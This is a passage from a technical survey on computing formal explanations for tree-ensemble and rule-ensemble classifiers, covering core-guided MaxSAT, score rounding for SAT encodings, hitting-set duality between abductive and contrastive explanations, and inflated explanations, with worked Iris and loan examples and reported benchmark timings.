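1. Ask a SAT solver to satisfy all the hard clauses and all the current soft clauses.
2. If it finds an assignment, stop. The cost so far is the lowest possible.
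3. Otherwise, take the unsatisfiable core that the SAT solver returns. Every assignment that satisfies the hard clauses violates at least one soft clause in the core, so add the smallest weight in the core to the cost.
4. Subtract that weight from every soft clause in the core, and discard the clauses whose weight is now zero.
5. Add new soft clauses of the same weight that limit how many clauses of the core may fail: "at most one", "at most two" and so on. Go back to step 1.

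The new clauses are needed because step 3 counts the penalty for only one failed clause in the core. If a second clause from the core also fails, the clause "at most one fails" is violated, which adds another penalty.

The toy loan classifier has the hard clauses (not x1) and (not x2 or not x3), and the soft clauses (x1), (x2) and (x3), each with weight 1. The soft clauses here are the feature values, and in the test for tree ensembles they are the leaf scores, but the solver works the same way.

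| Call | Soft clauses | SAT solver's result | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x1), (x2), (x3) | core {x1} | 1 |
| 2 | (x2), (x3) | core {x2, x3} | 2 |
| 3 | (x2 or x3) | satisfiable, for example by 010 | 2 |

The first core has a single clause, so the solver adds 1 to its lower bound on the total weight of falsified soft clauses and drops the clause. The second core has two clauses of weight 1. The solver adds 1 more to the bound, drops both clauses and requires that at most one of them be false, which is the clause (x2 or x3). The applicant 010 satisfies this clause and both hard clauses, so the minimum total weight is 2. This agrees with the earlier result that at most one of the three soft clauses can be true.

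The first core need not be minimal. If the SAT solver returns {x1, x2}, the MaxSAT solver adds 1 to the total penalty and replaces the two clauses with (x1 or x2). The next core is (x1 or x2) together with (x3), and the total penalty is again 2. A later core can thus contain a clause that replaced an earlier core.

Each increase in the cost is unavoidable, so the running total is always a lower bound on the minimum cost. The assignment found at the end has a cost equal to the final total, so that total is the minimum. The bound is useful even before the search finishes, because the sufficiency test only has to determine whether the lead can reach zero.

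### Using earlier work in later tests

One explanation may require dozens of sufficiency tests, each with K − 1 optimization problems. Starting a new solver for each problem would be wasteful, since the trees and leaf scores never change and the tests differ only in which features are fixed.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore create one MaxSAT solver per rival and reuse it for the whole explanation. They pass the fixed feature values to it as *assumptions*, literals that hold for one call only. The underlying SAT solver keeps its learned clauses between calls, because these follow from the formula whatever the assumptions are.

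The cores then contain assumptions as well as soft clauses, and the assumptions show which features the proof used. When a test finds X sufficient, the program collects the assumptions from all the cores for all the rivals. The corresponding features are sufficient by themselves, so the program can drop the others without testing them, as with an ordinary SAT solver. On the ann-thyroid data, which has 21 features, an explanation took an average of three sufficiency tests, though some of that saving may come from features that no tree uses. On the pendigits data, which has 16 features, the average was 17.

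The solver can also reuse the cores themselves. Suppose a program explains the setosa flower by trying to free sepal width, petal length and petal width in that order. (Sepal length appears in no tree and needs no test.) In the first test, with petal length and petal width fixed, the comparison with virginica could give two cores:

- R11 contradicts the assumption "petal length below 2.45", at a cost of 0.72452.
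- "not R1" contradicts the same assumption, at a cost of 0.72284.

Both cores remain valid in any later test that keeps petal length fixed. In the second test, petal length is free, so the program cannot use them. It finds a counterexample and keeps petal length in the explanation. In the third test, petal length is fixed again and petal width is free, so both cores apply. Their combined cost of 1.44736 exceeds virginica's ceiling of 1.30228, so the program settles the comparison without calling the SAT solver.

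The program stores each core as an implication in a second SAT solver. The left side contains the soft clauses, assumptions and earlier cores that the core depends on, and the right side is a new variable that stands for the core. Given the current assumptions, the solver quickly derives the valid cores by *unit propagation*, which sets a clause's last unassigned literal to true when all its other literals are false.

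### Heavy clauses first

Leaf scores can make the number of rounds very large, unlike in the toy example, because nearly every clause in a boosted-tree model has a different weight. If a core contains clauses of weight 0.72452 and 0.72284, the solver adds 0.72284 to its lower bound on the total weight of falsified clauses and keeps the first clause with the remaining weight of 0.00168. Remainders like this can appear in further cores, each of which raises the bound very little.

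The usual remedy is *stratification*, which divides the soft clauses into layers by weight. The solver optimizes the heaviest layer first, then adds the next layer and continues. One existing rule chooses the layers based on the number of distinct weights, but it fails on tree ensembles because almost all of the weights differ. Ignatiev and colleagues instead go through the weights from highest to lowest. A weight joins the current layer if it is closer to that layer's average than to the average of all the smaller weights. Otherwise, it starts a new layer.

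For virginica and setosa, the highest weight is 0.72452. The second, 0.72284, is 0.00168 below it and 0.39144 above the average of the remaining three, so it joins the first layer. The third, 0.41645, is 0.30723 below the first layer's average but only 0.12757 above the average of the two smaller weights, so it starts a second layer. The fourth, 0.41527, joins the second layer, and the fifth, 0.16249, forms a third layer alone.

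### Stopping before the optimum

The sufficiency test depends only on the sign of the lead, so in two situations the solver can stop before it finds the exact optimum.

The first is when the cost exceeds the ceiling. The cost can only rise, so the lead is then certain to be negative. In the test of petal length alone, the two cores for virginica described above are enough, although all five soft clauses fail at the full optimum.

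The other opportunity comes at the end of each layer, when the SAT solver has an assignment that satisfies the hard clauses. The program can compute the rival's actual lead for that assignment. If the lead is zero or more, the assignment is a counterexample, and the program doesn't need to look for a better one.

When all of the setosa flower's features are fixed except petal length, the first layer contains R11 and "not R1". R11 contradicts the fixed petal width, so the solver has to leave that clause, which has weight 0.72452, unsatisfied. It can satisfy "not R1" with any petal length of at least 2.45. If it chooses 5, virginica leads by 0.57776 and the test ends. If it chooses 2.5, virginica trails by 0.00118, and the solver goes on to the second layer, "not R9" and R2. These clauses force a petal length of at least 4.75, which produces the counterexample.

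### Comparisons with SMT

The SMT encoding compares the totals directly as real numbers. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues complain of the "insane decimal point precision" this involves. The MaxSAT encoding keeps the same precision, but only in the weights.

Their experiments covered 21 datasets. For each, they trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4, then explained up to 200 instances on a dual-core laptop without a time limit. The MaxSAT and SMT methods tried deleting features in the same order and returned the same explanations. MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds on average and SMT took 16.7. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

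| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT seconds: average, slowest | MaxSAT seconds: average, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 0.13, 2.78 | 0.11, 0.49 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 2.01, 12.50 | 0.69, 1.03 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 29.45, 125.78 | 3.99, 5.57 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 42.78, 439.87 | 10.13, 41.87 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 60.50, 464.07 | 11.94, 17.62 |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 150.86, 1,481.71 | 24.68, 40.57 |

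MaxSAT had a lower average time than the SMT solver on all 21 datasets, mostly because of the hard instances. Its slowest explanation for the texture data took 41 seconds, compared with almost 25 minutes for SMT. On ann-thyroid, though, the SMT solver was faster on 80% of the instances.

This happened even though the MaxSAT formula for texture has 82,625 clauses and the SMT formula has only 4,576 constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues attribute the speed to the variables that the core-guided solver introduces for statements such as "at most one of these clauses fails". These variables let the SAT solver learn facts about parts of the sum that it could not express using only the tests in the trees.

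Izza and colleagues later found that the incremental mode made the program faster on 98.6% of the instances, with an average speedup of 2.6-fold. They also ran MaxSAT and SMT on weighted-vote forests with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. MaxSAT found each abductive explanation within a minute, while SMT ran out of time on some instances of the larger models.

For contrastive explanations, however, SMT could be faster than MaxSAT on small models with two classes, where changing one feature is often enough to change the prediction. MaxSAT scaled better on models with many classes, partly because Izza and colleagues changed the order in which it tries the rivals. A test ends once any rival has a lead of zero or more, so trying the likely winner first saves time. The same two or three classes tend to win repeatedly while the program computes a contrastive explanation, so it tries recent winners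 first. It also starts each search from the last counterexample. On one dataset with three classes and 40 features, these changes reduced the average time from 24.36 to 3.54 seconds.

### Rules instead of trees

MaxSAT becomes slow when a model has thousands of paths, as an image-recognition model may. To deal with this, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, replace the trees with rules, and they round the scores so that an ordinary SAT solver can do the comparison.

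A *rule ensemble* gives each class a default score and then adds the scores of all rules whose conditions hold. A rule is like a single path from a tree. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 paths, but a rule with six conditions is still one rule, and the user sets the number of rules in advance. The encoding is also simpler, because it needs no clauses to ensure that an input follows exactly one path per tree. Hu and colleagues train their rules with a program called Boomer. Their example for the Iris data has six rules:

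| Condition | Score added |
|---|---|
| default | setosa −0.31356, versicolor −0.29661, virginica −0.38136 |
| petal length ≤ 2.45 | setosa 0.38446 |
| petal length ≤ 2.45 | versicolor −0.20587 |
| petal width > 1.75 | virginica 0.38542 |
| petal length > 2.45 | setosa −0.20329 |
| petal length > 5.05, sepal width > 2.75 | versicolor −0.20348 |
| petal width > 1.75 | virginica 0.27310 |

For the setosa flower, the totals are 0.07090 for setosa, −0.50248 for versicolor and −0.38136 for virginica, so this model also predicts setosa. The correct explanation is petal length together with petal width. Hu and colleagues mistakenly give petal length alone, the same explanation as for the trees. That leaves petal width free to vary, and a width above 1.75 raises the virginica total to 0.27716, which changes the prediction to virginica. Two models can therefore make the same prediction for an instance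 but have different explanations for it.

The MaxSAT method works for rules with little change. To use a SAT solver instead, Hu and colleagues write the condition that the rival class's total is at least the predicted class's total as a pseudo-Boolean constraint. If the solver can satisfy this constraint together with the encoded rules and the fixed features, it has found a counterexample. Each rival still needs a separate problem, but each problem is now a yes-or-no question.

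Standard encodings of pseudo-Boolean constraints need whole numbers, so the method rounds every score to one or two decimals and multiplies by 10 or 100. In the Iris rules with one decimal, let A mean "petal length ≤ 2.45", B "petal length > 2.45" and C "petal width > 1.75". Virginica's total is −0.4 + 0.7 × C, and setosa's is −0.3 + 0.4 × A − 0.2 × B. Requiring the first to be at least the second gives

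7 × C + 4 × (not A) + 2 × B ≥ 5

With petal length fixed at 1.4, A is true and B is false. The constraint then holds exactly when C is true, as in the counterexample above.

If all the numbers in a constraint have a common divisor, dividing by it makes the constraint smaller. With D for the condition of the fifth rule, the versicolor constraint is 6 × (not A) + 2 × B + 2 × (not D) ≥ 8, which reduces to

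3 × (not A) + B + (not D) ≥ 4

With two decimals, the virginica constraint becomes 66 × C + 38 × (not A) + 20 × B ≥ 45. Larger numbers require more clauses. For one rule model that Hu and colleagues trained on images, the encoding grows from 227,182 clauses with one decimal to 954,185 with two.

### How much the rounding saves

On 21 tabular datasets, the rule models had about a third as many rules as the tree models had paths, and their average test accuracy was almost the same (93.1% against 93.3%). With MaxSAT, an explanation took 0.72 seconds on average for the trees and 0.09 seconds for the rules. The SAT method reduced this to 0.02 seconds with two decimals and 0.01 seconds with one. All four are fast enough for most purposes at this scale.

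The harder test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues trained seven tree models and six rule models with 10,000 to 20,000 paths or rules each. They explained each model's classifications of 100 images, with a limit of 7,200 seconds per explanation. The table shows the lowest and highest results for each kind of model. The times include only explanations that finished.

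| Model | Scores and solver | Average seconds | Explanations finished, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees | exact, MaxSAT | 2,853 to 5,183 | 87 to 100 |
| trees | two decimals, SAT | 2,278 to 4,593 | 2 to 68 |
| trees | one decimal, SAT | 39 to 354 | 99 to 100 |
| rules | exact, MaxSAT | 2,268 to 5,209 | 65 to 100 |
| rules | two decimals, SAT | 568 to 1,601 | 91 to 100 |
| rules | one decimal, SAT | 13 to 33 | 100 |

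Hu and colleagues report an overall average of about 24 seconds for rules rounded to one decimal and 1,064 seconds for rules rounded to two, compared with 3,773 seconds for trees with exact scores and MaxSAT. They present this as an argument for rule ensembles, but rounding to one decimal lowered the rule models' test accuracy by 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points, from an initial 95.0% to 95.8%. The tree models started at 95.7% to 97.0% and lost at most 0.1 points.

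Tree models with scores rounded to one decimal therefore look like the better choice for these images. They took 144 seconds on average, six times as long as the fastest rule models but far less than the rule models with two decimals. They were also more accurate than both. One tree model with 40 trees per class kept its accuracy of 96.5% after rounding, while its average time fell from 3,431 seconds to 62. No rule model was as accurate as that, even with exact scores. Much of the improvement thus comes from rounding, which does not require replacing the trees.

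The SAT method still performs poorly with more precise scores. With two decimals, it finished far fewer explanations for the tree models than MaxSAT did with exact scores. Hu and colleagues describe their approach as intractable when the scores need more decimals, because the pseudo-Boolean constraints become too large. MaxSAT remains the better option when a tree model's scores must stay unchanged.

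As with the rounded neurons described earlier, the proof covers only the rounded model. The explanations may not hold for the original model, even when both models have the same accuracy on test data.

The small boosted-tree model for Iris shows that rounding can change an explanation. With exact scores, petal length alone is sufficient for the setosa flower, because versicolor can reach at most 0.64125 against setosa's 0.72284. With each leaf score rounded to one decimal, setosa gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and versicolor can reach the same total. The test counts this tie as a counterexample, so it rejects petal length alone, and the explanation becomes petal length together with sepal width. Rounding to two decimals avoids the tie, since the totals are then 0.73 and 0.64.

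## Finding the smallest explanation, or all of them

The deletion loop returns an explanation with no redundant features, but another explanation of the same decision may be far shorter. Suppose a bank approves anyone who offers full collateral or meets all of 19 other conditions, and an applicant does both. Collateral alone is an abductive explanation of the approval, and so are the 19 conditions together. Both are minimal, but only the first is a *smallest* explanation, one with the fewest features. Deletion returns the longer one if it tries removing collateral first.

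To guarantee that an explanation is the smallest, a program has to rule out every set with fewer features. Each contrastive explanation rules out many of these sets at once, so the program doesn't have to test them one by one.

### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) showed in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, a result that has a short direct proof.

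The first half rests on the claim that a set X is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation:

- If X misses a contrastive explanation Y, all of Y can vary while X stays fixed. The prediction can then change, so X is not sufficient.
- If X is not sufficient, varying the features outside X can change the prediction. Those features therefore contain a contrastive explanation, which X misses.

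The sufficient sets are thus the same as the hitting sets, so the minimal ones are also the same. For the reverse, varying a set Y can change the prediction exactly when Y hits every abductive explanation:

- If Y misses an abductive explanation, that explanation stays fixed and forces the prediction.
- If varying Y cannot change the prediction, the features outside Y are sufficient. They therefore contain an abductive explanation, which Y misses.

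The approved applicant (1,1,1) has the contrastive explanations {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The set {x1} hits both. A hitting set without x1 needs x2 for the first and x3 for the second, which gives {x2, x3}. The sets {x1} and {x2, x3} are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both of these must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, which gives the contrastive explanations again.

The boosted-tree model for Iris classifies a flower with sepal length 6.5, sepal width 3.0, petal length 5.5 and petal width 2.0 as virginica. At this petal length, versicolor outscores virginica, by 0.24801 to 0.16249, only if the sepal width is below 2.95 and the petal width is below 1.7. Petal length and either width are therefore enough to guarantee virginica, and these two pairs are the abductive explanations. The contrastive explanations are petal length alone and the two widths together.

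### The smallest abductive explanation

A program can use this relation before it knows all the contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, describe the approach for abduction problems in general, and Izza and colleagues adapt it to tree ensembles:

1. Start with an empty collection of contrastive explanations.
2. Find a smallest set H that hits everything in the collection.
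3. Test whether H is sufficient. If it is, return H.
4. If not, extract a contrastive explanation that H misses, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Any sufficient set hits all contrastive explanations, including those in the collection, so it has at least as many features as H. The first H that passes the test is therefore a smallest explanation. H hits everything already in the collection, so each contrastive explanation it misses is new, and the loop must therefore end.

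For the approved applicant, a run could look like this:

| Round | Contrastive explanations so far | H | Counterexample | New contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty set | 000 | {x1, x3} |
| 2 | {x1, x3} | {x3} | 001 | {x1, x2} |
| 3 | {x1, x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1} | none | none |

In the first round, the counterexample 000 differs from the instance in all three features. Changing x2 back to 1 gives 010, which the classifier still refuses. Changing x1 or x3 back as well would lead to approval, so the remaining set is {x1, x3}. In the second round, {x1} and {x3} both hit the collection, and the program would have finished one round earlier if it had chosen {x1}.

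Finding H is a MaxSAT problem. Each contrastive explanation becomes a hard clause, such as (x1 or x3), and each feature gets a soft clause that favors leaving it out. AbHS, an earlier algorithm for general abduction, uses an integer programming solver for this step. It also skips the shrinking and adds every feature that the counterexample changed. In the first round, this would add {x1, x2, x3}, a weaker condition that {x2} alone satisfies.

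### Why the smallest is harder to find

Deletion needs one test per feature, but the hitting-set loop may need exponentially many rounds. The underlying question is also harder in form, because it asks whether there is a set of at most k features such that all inputs agreeing with the instance on that set get the same class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that this question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ for random forests. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of "there is ... for all" problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

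Some solvers directly accept formulas that combine "there is a set" with "for all inputs". Ignatiev and colleagues tried one on general abduction problems, and it solved none of their benchmarks. The hitting-set loop splits the two conditions, using one solver to find a candidate set and another to check it for all inputs.

Audemard and colleagues could rarely find a smallest explanation for a random forest. They tried 250 instances from each of 15 datasets, with trees up to depth 8 and a limit of 600 seconds per instance. The search finished for only 10 of the 3,750 instances, all from one dataset about reoffending.

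### The smallest contrastive explanation

A smallest contrastive explanation is easier to find, because one altered input is enough to show that changing a set of features can change the prediction. MaxSAT can find one using hard clauses that require a different class and soft clauses that each keep one feature at its value. An optimal solution violates as few soft clauses as possible, so the features it changes form a smallest contrastive explanation.

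For the approved applicant, the optimum violates two soft clauses, so no single change can lead to refusal. The size of this explanation measures how robust the prediction is. For the black-and-white images described earlier, it is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the network's output.

For boosted trees, this reverses the encoding of the MaxSAT sufficiency test. The feature values are soft instead of the leaf scores, and a hard pseudo-Boolean constraint requires the rival class's total score to exceed the predicted class's. With more than two classes, Izza and colleagues solve one problem per rival and keep the smallest answer. Each later problem can require an answer smaller than the best so far.

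They compared these explanations with ordinary minimal ones, with averages as follows:

| Model | Minimal: features, seconds | Smallest: features, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| forests with majority voting | 3, 0.31 | 1.79, 1.55 |
| forests with weighted voting | 3.31, 3.51 | 1.66, 18.10 |
| boosted trees | 1.88, 1.30 | 1.52, 4.30 |

For boosted trees, the extra time spent searching for the smallest explanation is usually wasted, since the first explanation found was already as small as possible in 82.6% of cases. The search is easier to justify for forests with weighted voting, where the average explanation for one dataset of handwritten characters fell from 8.14 features to 1.46. Running time also depends on the solver. RC2, the core-guided solver that worked well for sufficiency tests, came close to the 600-second limit on several instances, while Google's OR-Tools was faster and more consistent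 on the larger models.

The solver's assignment supplies both a contrastive explanation and a counterfactual, which is a particular altered input. One contrastive explanation can have many counterfactuals. For the setosa flower, the contrastive explanation is petal length, and changing it to 2.5 gives versicolor while changing it to 5 gives virginica. A smallest contrastive explanation minimizes only the number of changed features, so it may require a large change in one measurement where small changes in two would do.

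A user can instead ask what would change the prediction to a particular class, but Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the hitting-set relation then no longer holds. For example, the virginica flower can be classified as setosa only if its petal length changes, so petal length is the only contrastive explanation for that class and the only minimal hitting set. Fixing petal length rules out setosa but does not guarantee a prediction of virginica, because the flower could still be classified as versicolor.

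### Listing every explanation

Contrastive explanations are simple to list. After finding one, the program adds a clause that requires at least one of the features in that explanation to keep its value, then searches again. Ignatiev and colleagues know of no similarly simple way to list abductive explanations, so programs usually find both kinds together.

MARCO, short for "Mapping Regions of Constraints", does this with a second formula, the map, which records the unexplored sets of features. In *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023), a SAT solver picks an unexplored set, and the program tests whether it is sufficient. If it is, the program deletes unneeded features to get an abductive explanation, and a new clause blocks every set that contains that explanation. If not, the program adds as many features as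 it can while keeping the set insufficient. The features still missing form a contrastive explanation, and a new clause requires every later set to include at least one of them.

For the approved applicant, let p1 mean "x1 is in the set", and likewise for p2 and p3:

| Set tested | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Clause added to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x2, x3} | yes | abductive {x2, x3} | not p2 or not p3 |
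| {x1, x2} | yes | abductive {x1} | not p1 |
| {x2} | no | contrastive {x1, x3} | p1 or p3 |
| {x3} | no | contrastive {x1, x2} | p1 or p2 |

The four clauses contradict each other, which proves that the list is complete. Every round produces one new explanation, either abductive or contrastive. If the map solver always picks a smallest unexplored set that hits the known contrastive explanations, the abductive explanations need no shrinking and appear from smallest to largest.

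Ignatiev and colleagues used such a method to list all explanations for boosted-tree models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. The table gives averages per instance, except for the slowest time.

| Dataset | Abductive: number, size | Contrastive: number, size | Seconds: average, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8, 1.9 | 2.0, 1.4 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Compas | 2.5, 3.8 | 4.6, 1.5 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Spambase | 8.1, 4.6 | 10.6, 2.3 | 2.9, 23.1 |
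| Adult | 9.4, 5.3 | 11.9, 2.4 | 1.4, 13.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4, 6.4 | 21.1, 2.6 | 1.0, 8.9 |
| German | 59.2, 7.5 | 66.8, 3.6 | 16.9, 193.0 |

According to the paper, listing every explanation takes at most a couple of seconds on average. That is roughly right for every dataset except the German credit data, where one instance needed 7,829 solver calls. Spambase was manageable partly because each email had been cut to ten words.

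The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier returns yes when at least 10 of 20 features are 1, and all 20 are 1 in the instance being explained. Any 10 features form an abductive explanation and any 11 form a contrastive one, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations and 167,960 contrastive ones. One kind can also greatly outnumber the other. If the classifier instead returns yes when at least one feature in each of ten separate pairs is 1, the same instance has only ten contrastive explanations, which are the pairs themselves, but 1,024 abductive ones, each consisting of one feature from every pair.

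A partial list of explanations can still be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to tell real handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network, then listed the first 2,000 contrastive explanations of individual images in order of size. For a real 6, many of these explanations were single pixels near the edge of the image. The fakes sometimes had a few gray pixels there, which was rare in real digits, so the model had learned to recognize a defect of the generator. The experiments limited the model's scores to five digits.

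### Asking about one feature

Someone can find out whether a decision involved age without listing every explanation. A feature is *necessary* for a prediction if every abductive explanation contains it, and *relevant* if at least one does. For the virginica flower, petal length is necessary, the two widths are relevant but not necessary, and sepal length is irrelevant.

Checking whether a feature is necessary takes one test, the same one that the deletion loop applies to its first feature. A feature is necessary exactly when it is a contrastive explanation by itself.

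Relevance is harder to decide. Finding one explanation that contains the feature shows that it is relevant, but if an explanation omits the feature, another may still contain it. Testing the feature last in the deletion loop helps, but the loop can still miss an explanation that contains it. For the approved applicant, the order x1, x3, x2 returns {x2, x3}, which shows that x2 is relevant, but the order x3, x1, x2 returns {x1}.

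A program can instead look for any sufficient set that stops being sufficient without the feature. The set doesn't have to be minimal, because every abductive explanation inside it must contain the feature. This is again a "there is ... for all" question, so a similar loop applies. The program picks a set that hits the known contrastive explanations, tests it, and derives a new contrastive explanation from each failure. If the feature is in no abductive explanation, it is in no contrastive one either, because each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only one that hits some set in the collection.

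A query language can express such questions as logical formulas, so each one doesn't need its own program. Its variables stand for partial instances, in which some features have values and others are blank. Its basic conditions include "every way of filling in the blanks gives class c" and "this partial instance contains that one". Relevance, necessity and minimum size are short formulas in this language, and a program can translate them into SAT solver calls. The language makes the questions easier to write, but a query about relevance is still as hard to answer.

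### Giving up minimality in random forests

For random forests, Audemard and colleagues propose *majoritary reasons*, which are much easier to compute than abductive explanations. A majoritary reason is a set of feature values that forces each tree in some majority to cast the same vote, and that stops doing so if any feature is dropped. It is always sufficient for the forest's prediction, but it may contain features that an abductive explanation would not need.

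In one example, a forest of three trees recognizes Cattleya orchids by fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. For a plant with all four traits, fragrance and sympodial growth together form an abductive explanation. Any plant with both gets at least two votes, but not always from the same two trees. A majoritary reason must guarantee votes from the same two trees, so it needs a third trait, either the leaves or the large flowers. In larger forests, a majoritary reason can contain arbitrarily many redundant features.

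In return, the program can check each tree separately, which is fast. It starts with all the features and drops each one if a majority of trees would still be certain to vote the same way. The running time is proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest, and the method needs no solver.

Finding a smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete, which makes it a natural problem for partial MaxSAT, the version in which all soft clauses have equal weight. Take the toy loan forest, whose trees test x1, test x2 and x3, and always approve, in that order. Let t1, t2 and t3 mean that a tree belongs to the chosen majority, and let k1, k2 and k3 mean that the explanation keeps a feature. Besides requiring at least two of the t variables to be true, the hard clauses are:

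(not t1 or k1), (not t2 or k2), (not t2 or k3)

Each clause blocks one path to refusal in a chosen tree. The soft clauses (not k1), (not k2) and (not k3) favour dropping features. The best solution chooses the first and third trees and keeps only x1.

In most of Audemard and colleagues' experiments, the majoritary reasons were slightly smaller than the abductive explanations, even though every majoritary reason contains an abductive explanation that is at least as small. This happened because they ran the greedy method in 50 random orders and kept the smallest result, but computed only one abductive explanation per instance. The comparison shows the value of repeating a fast method, not that majoritary reasons are inherently shorter. A program could also run the deletion loop on the best majoritary reason to remove any redundant features.

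The MaxSAT method found smallest majoritary reasons for a dataset of 215 students, but did not find them within 600 seconds for two datasets with 5,000 and 100,000 features. After 10 seconds, a solver that reports its best solution so far still produced shorter explanations than the abductive ones. For the dataset with 5,000 features, these typically contained well over 200 features, which is too many for most people to use.

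### Choosing by cost

A longer explanation is sometimes more useful than the shortest one. A doctor may want a few technical measurements, while a patient may prefer a longer explanation in familiar terms. Törnblom and colleagues therefore give each feature a penalty and look for an explanation with the lowest total. If collateral has a penalty of 3 in the toy example and the other two features have a penalty of 1 each, the best explanation of the approval is {x2, x3} instead of {x1}.

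The m-MARCO algorithm lists explanations as MARCO does but discards any candidate that scores worse than the best explanation so far, without testing whether the candidate is sufficient. Overall, it was about twice as fast as listing every explanation.

Both algorithms run faster with a sufficiency test that uses ranges of scores instead of clauses. The program computes the lowest and highest score each tree can give while the chosen features stay fixed, then adds up these ranges. For the setosa flower with only petal length fixed, neither rival's highest possible total reaches setosa's lowest, so this one calculation shows that petal length is sufficient. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the inputs according to the leaves of one tree and repeats the calculation for each part. Törnblom and colleagues report an overall speedup of 2,400 times over the best earlier method for computing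 minimal explanations.

With this test, they could list all the minimal explanations for several predictions. Some predictions had more than 100,000. Only a small portion of these explanations had the lowest cost, and they were much shorter than the rest. Every feature had a cost of 1 in all of these experiments, so the results show the benefit of short explanations but don't test costs chosen for a particular audience.

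## Changing the definition: value ranges, impossible inputs, nearby inputs and probabilities

If every explanation of a decision is too narrow, too long or too slow to compute, choosing the best one does not help, but the user can loosen the definition of an explanation. The new definition can replace exact feature values with ranges, leave out inputs that cannot occur, consider only inputs near the instance, or accept a high probability instead of certainty.

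### Ranges instead of exact values

An explanation that fixes a patient's height at 1.82 m does not apply to someone who is 1.81 m tall. An *inflated explanation* replaces each exact value vᵢ with a set of values Eᵢ that contains it:

for all x in the input space: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Here X is an abductive explanation, and no set Eᵢ can grow without breaking the condition. The guarantee is stronger because it covers more inputs. For example, the dolphin explanation from the introduction, "no gills and length 5", becomes "no gills and length 3 or 5".

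For the Iris flower with sepal width 3.0, petal length 5.5 and petal width 2.0, which the boosted-tree model classifies as virginica, the two explanations become:

- petal length at least 4.75 and petal width at least 1.7
- petal length at least 4.75 and sepal width at least 2.95

Contrastive explanations also improve, but by narrowing the set of values they allow. Izza and colleagues take a model that predicts a high risk of disease for people who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg, age is a contrastive explanation, but most people would want to know which ages lower the risk. The refined explanation narrows the age range from 20–80 to below 60. Ji and Darwiche similarly refine an explanation for Susan, the patient described earlier, whose blood type and weight together form a contrastive explanation. There are six ways to change both,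 but some don't change the prediction. The refined explanation allows only two, blood type O with either normal weight or underweight, and both change the prediction.

The simplest algorithm starts from an abductive explanation and widens one feature's range as far as the sufficiency test allows, then moves on to the next feature. The result depends on the order. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a small network that shows why. It has three features between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons, which output 2x₁ + x₃ and x₂ − x₁ − x₃, or 0 if that is negative. The network predicts class 1 if the first output is at least four times the second, which simplifies to

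6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂

The input (1, 1, 3) is in class 1, and {x₁, x₃} is one of its explanations. The ranges for x₁ and x₃ must keep 6x₁ + 5x₃ at or above 16, since x₂ may be as high as 4. Widening x₁ first gives ranges of 1/6 to 4 for x₁ and 3 to 4 for x₃. Widening x₃ first gives 1 to 4 for x₁ and 2 to 4 for x₃, which covers over 50% more combinations of the two features.

Separate ranges also cannot express that a high x₃ makes up for a low x₁. Kolárik and colleagues capture this with *Craig interpolation*, which takes a proof that two formulas contradict each other and extracts a condition on the variables they share. For this network, one valid condition is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Such conditions can cover far more inputs than ranges, but they become hard to read when there are many features.

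### The most general explanation

Izza and colleagues search for the inflated explanation that covers the largest part of the input space. They calculate coverage by multiplying the shares of each feature's domain that the explanation's ranges include. For the virginica flower, if each domain runs from the lowest to the highest measurement in the Iris data, the shares are 36% for petal length, 60% for sepal width and 33% for petal width. The explanation with petal length and sepal width therefore covers 22% of the space, and the one with petal length and petal width covers 12%.

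The algorithm resembles the hitting-set loop for the smallest explanation. One solver proposes the largest ranges that avoid all known counterexamples, and another looks for a new counterexample inside them. The first proposal without a counterexample is a most general explanation. A run for the virginica flower could look like this:

| Round | Proposed ranges | Counterexample | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
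| 1 | everything | petal length 4 | petal length must start at 4.75 |
| 2 | petal length ≥ 4.75 | sepal width 2.5, petal width 1.0 | sepal width must start at 2.95, or petal width at 1.7 |
| 3 | petal length ≥ 4.75, sepal width ≥ 2.95 | none | none |

Proposing the ranges is a MaxSAT problem. Coverage is a product of shares, but MaxSAT adds weights, so the program uses the logarithm of each share as its weight. The simplest encoding has one variable for every possible range of a feature, and the number of ranges can grow with the square of the number of thresholds. A second encoding adds variables for the lower and upper limits, so a single short clause can exclude each counterexample. Izza and colleagues rewrote this encoding as an integer program.

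They tested all three on 12 datasets, with 25 instances each and a timeout of 900 seconds per instance. The table shows averages for random forests with majority voting. The MaxSAT column is for the encoding with limits.

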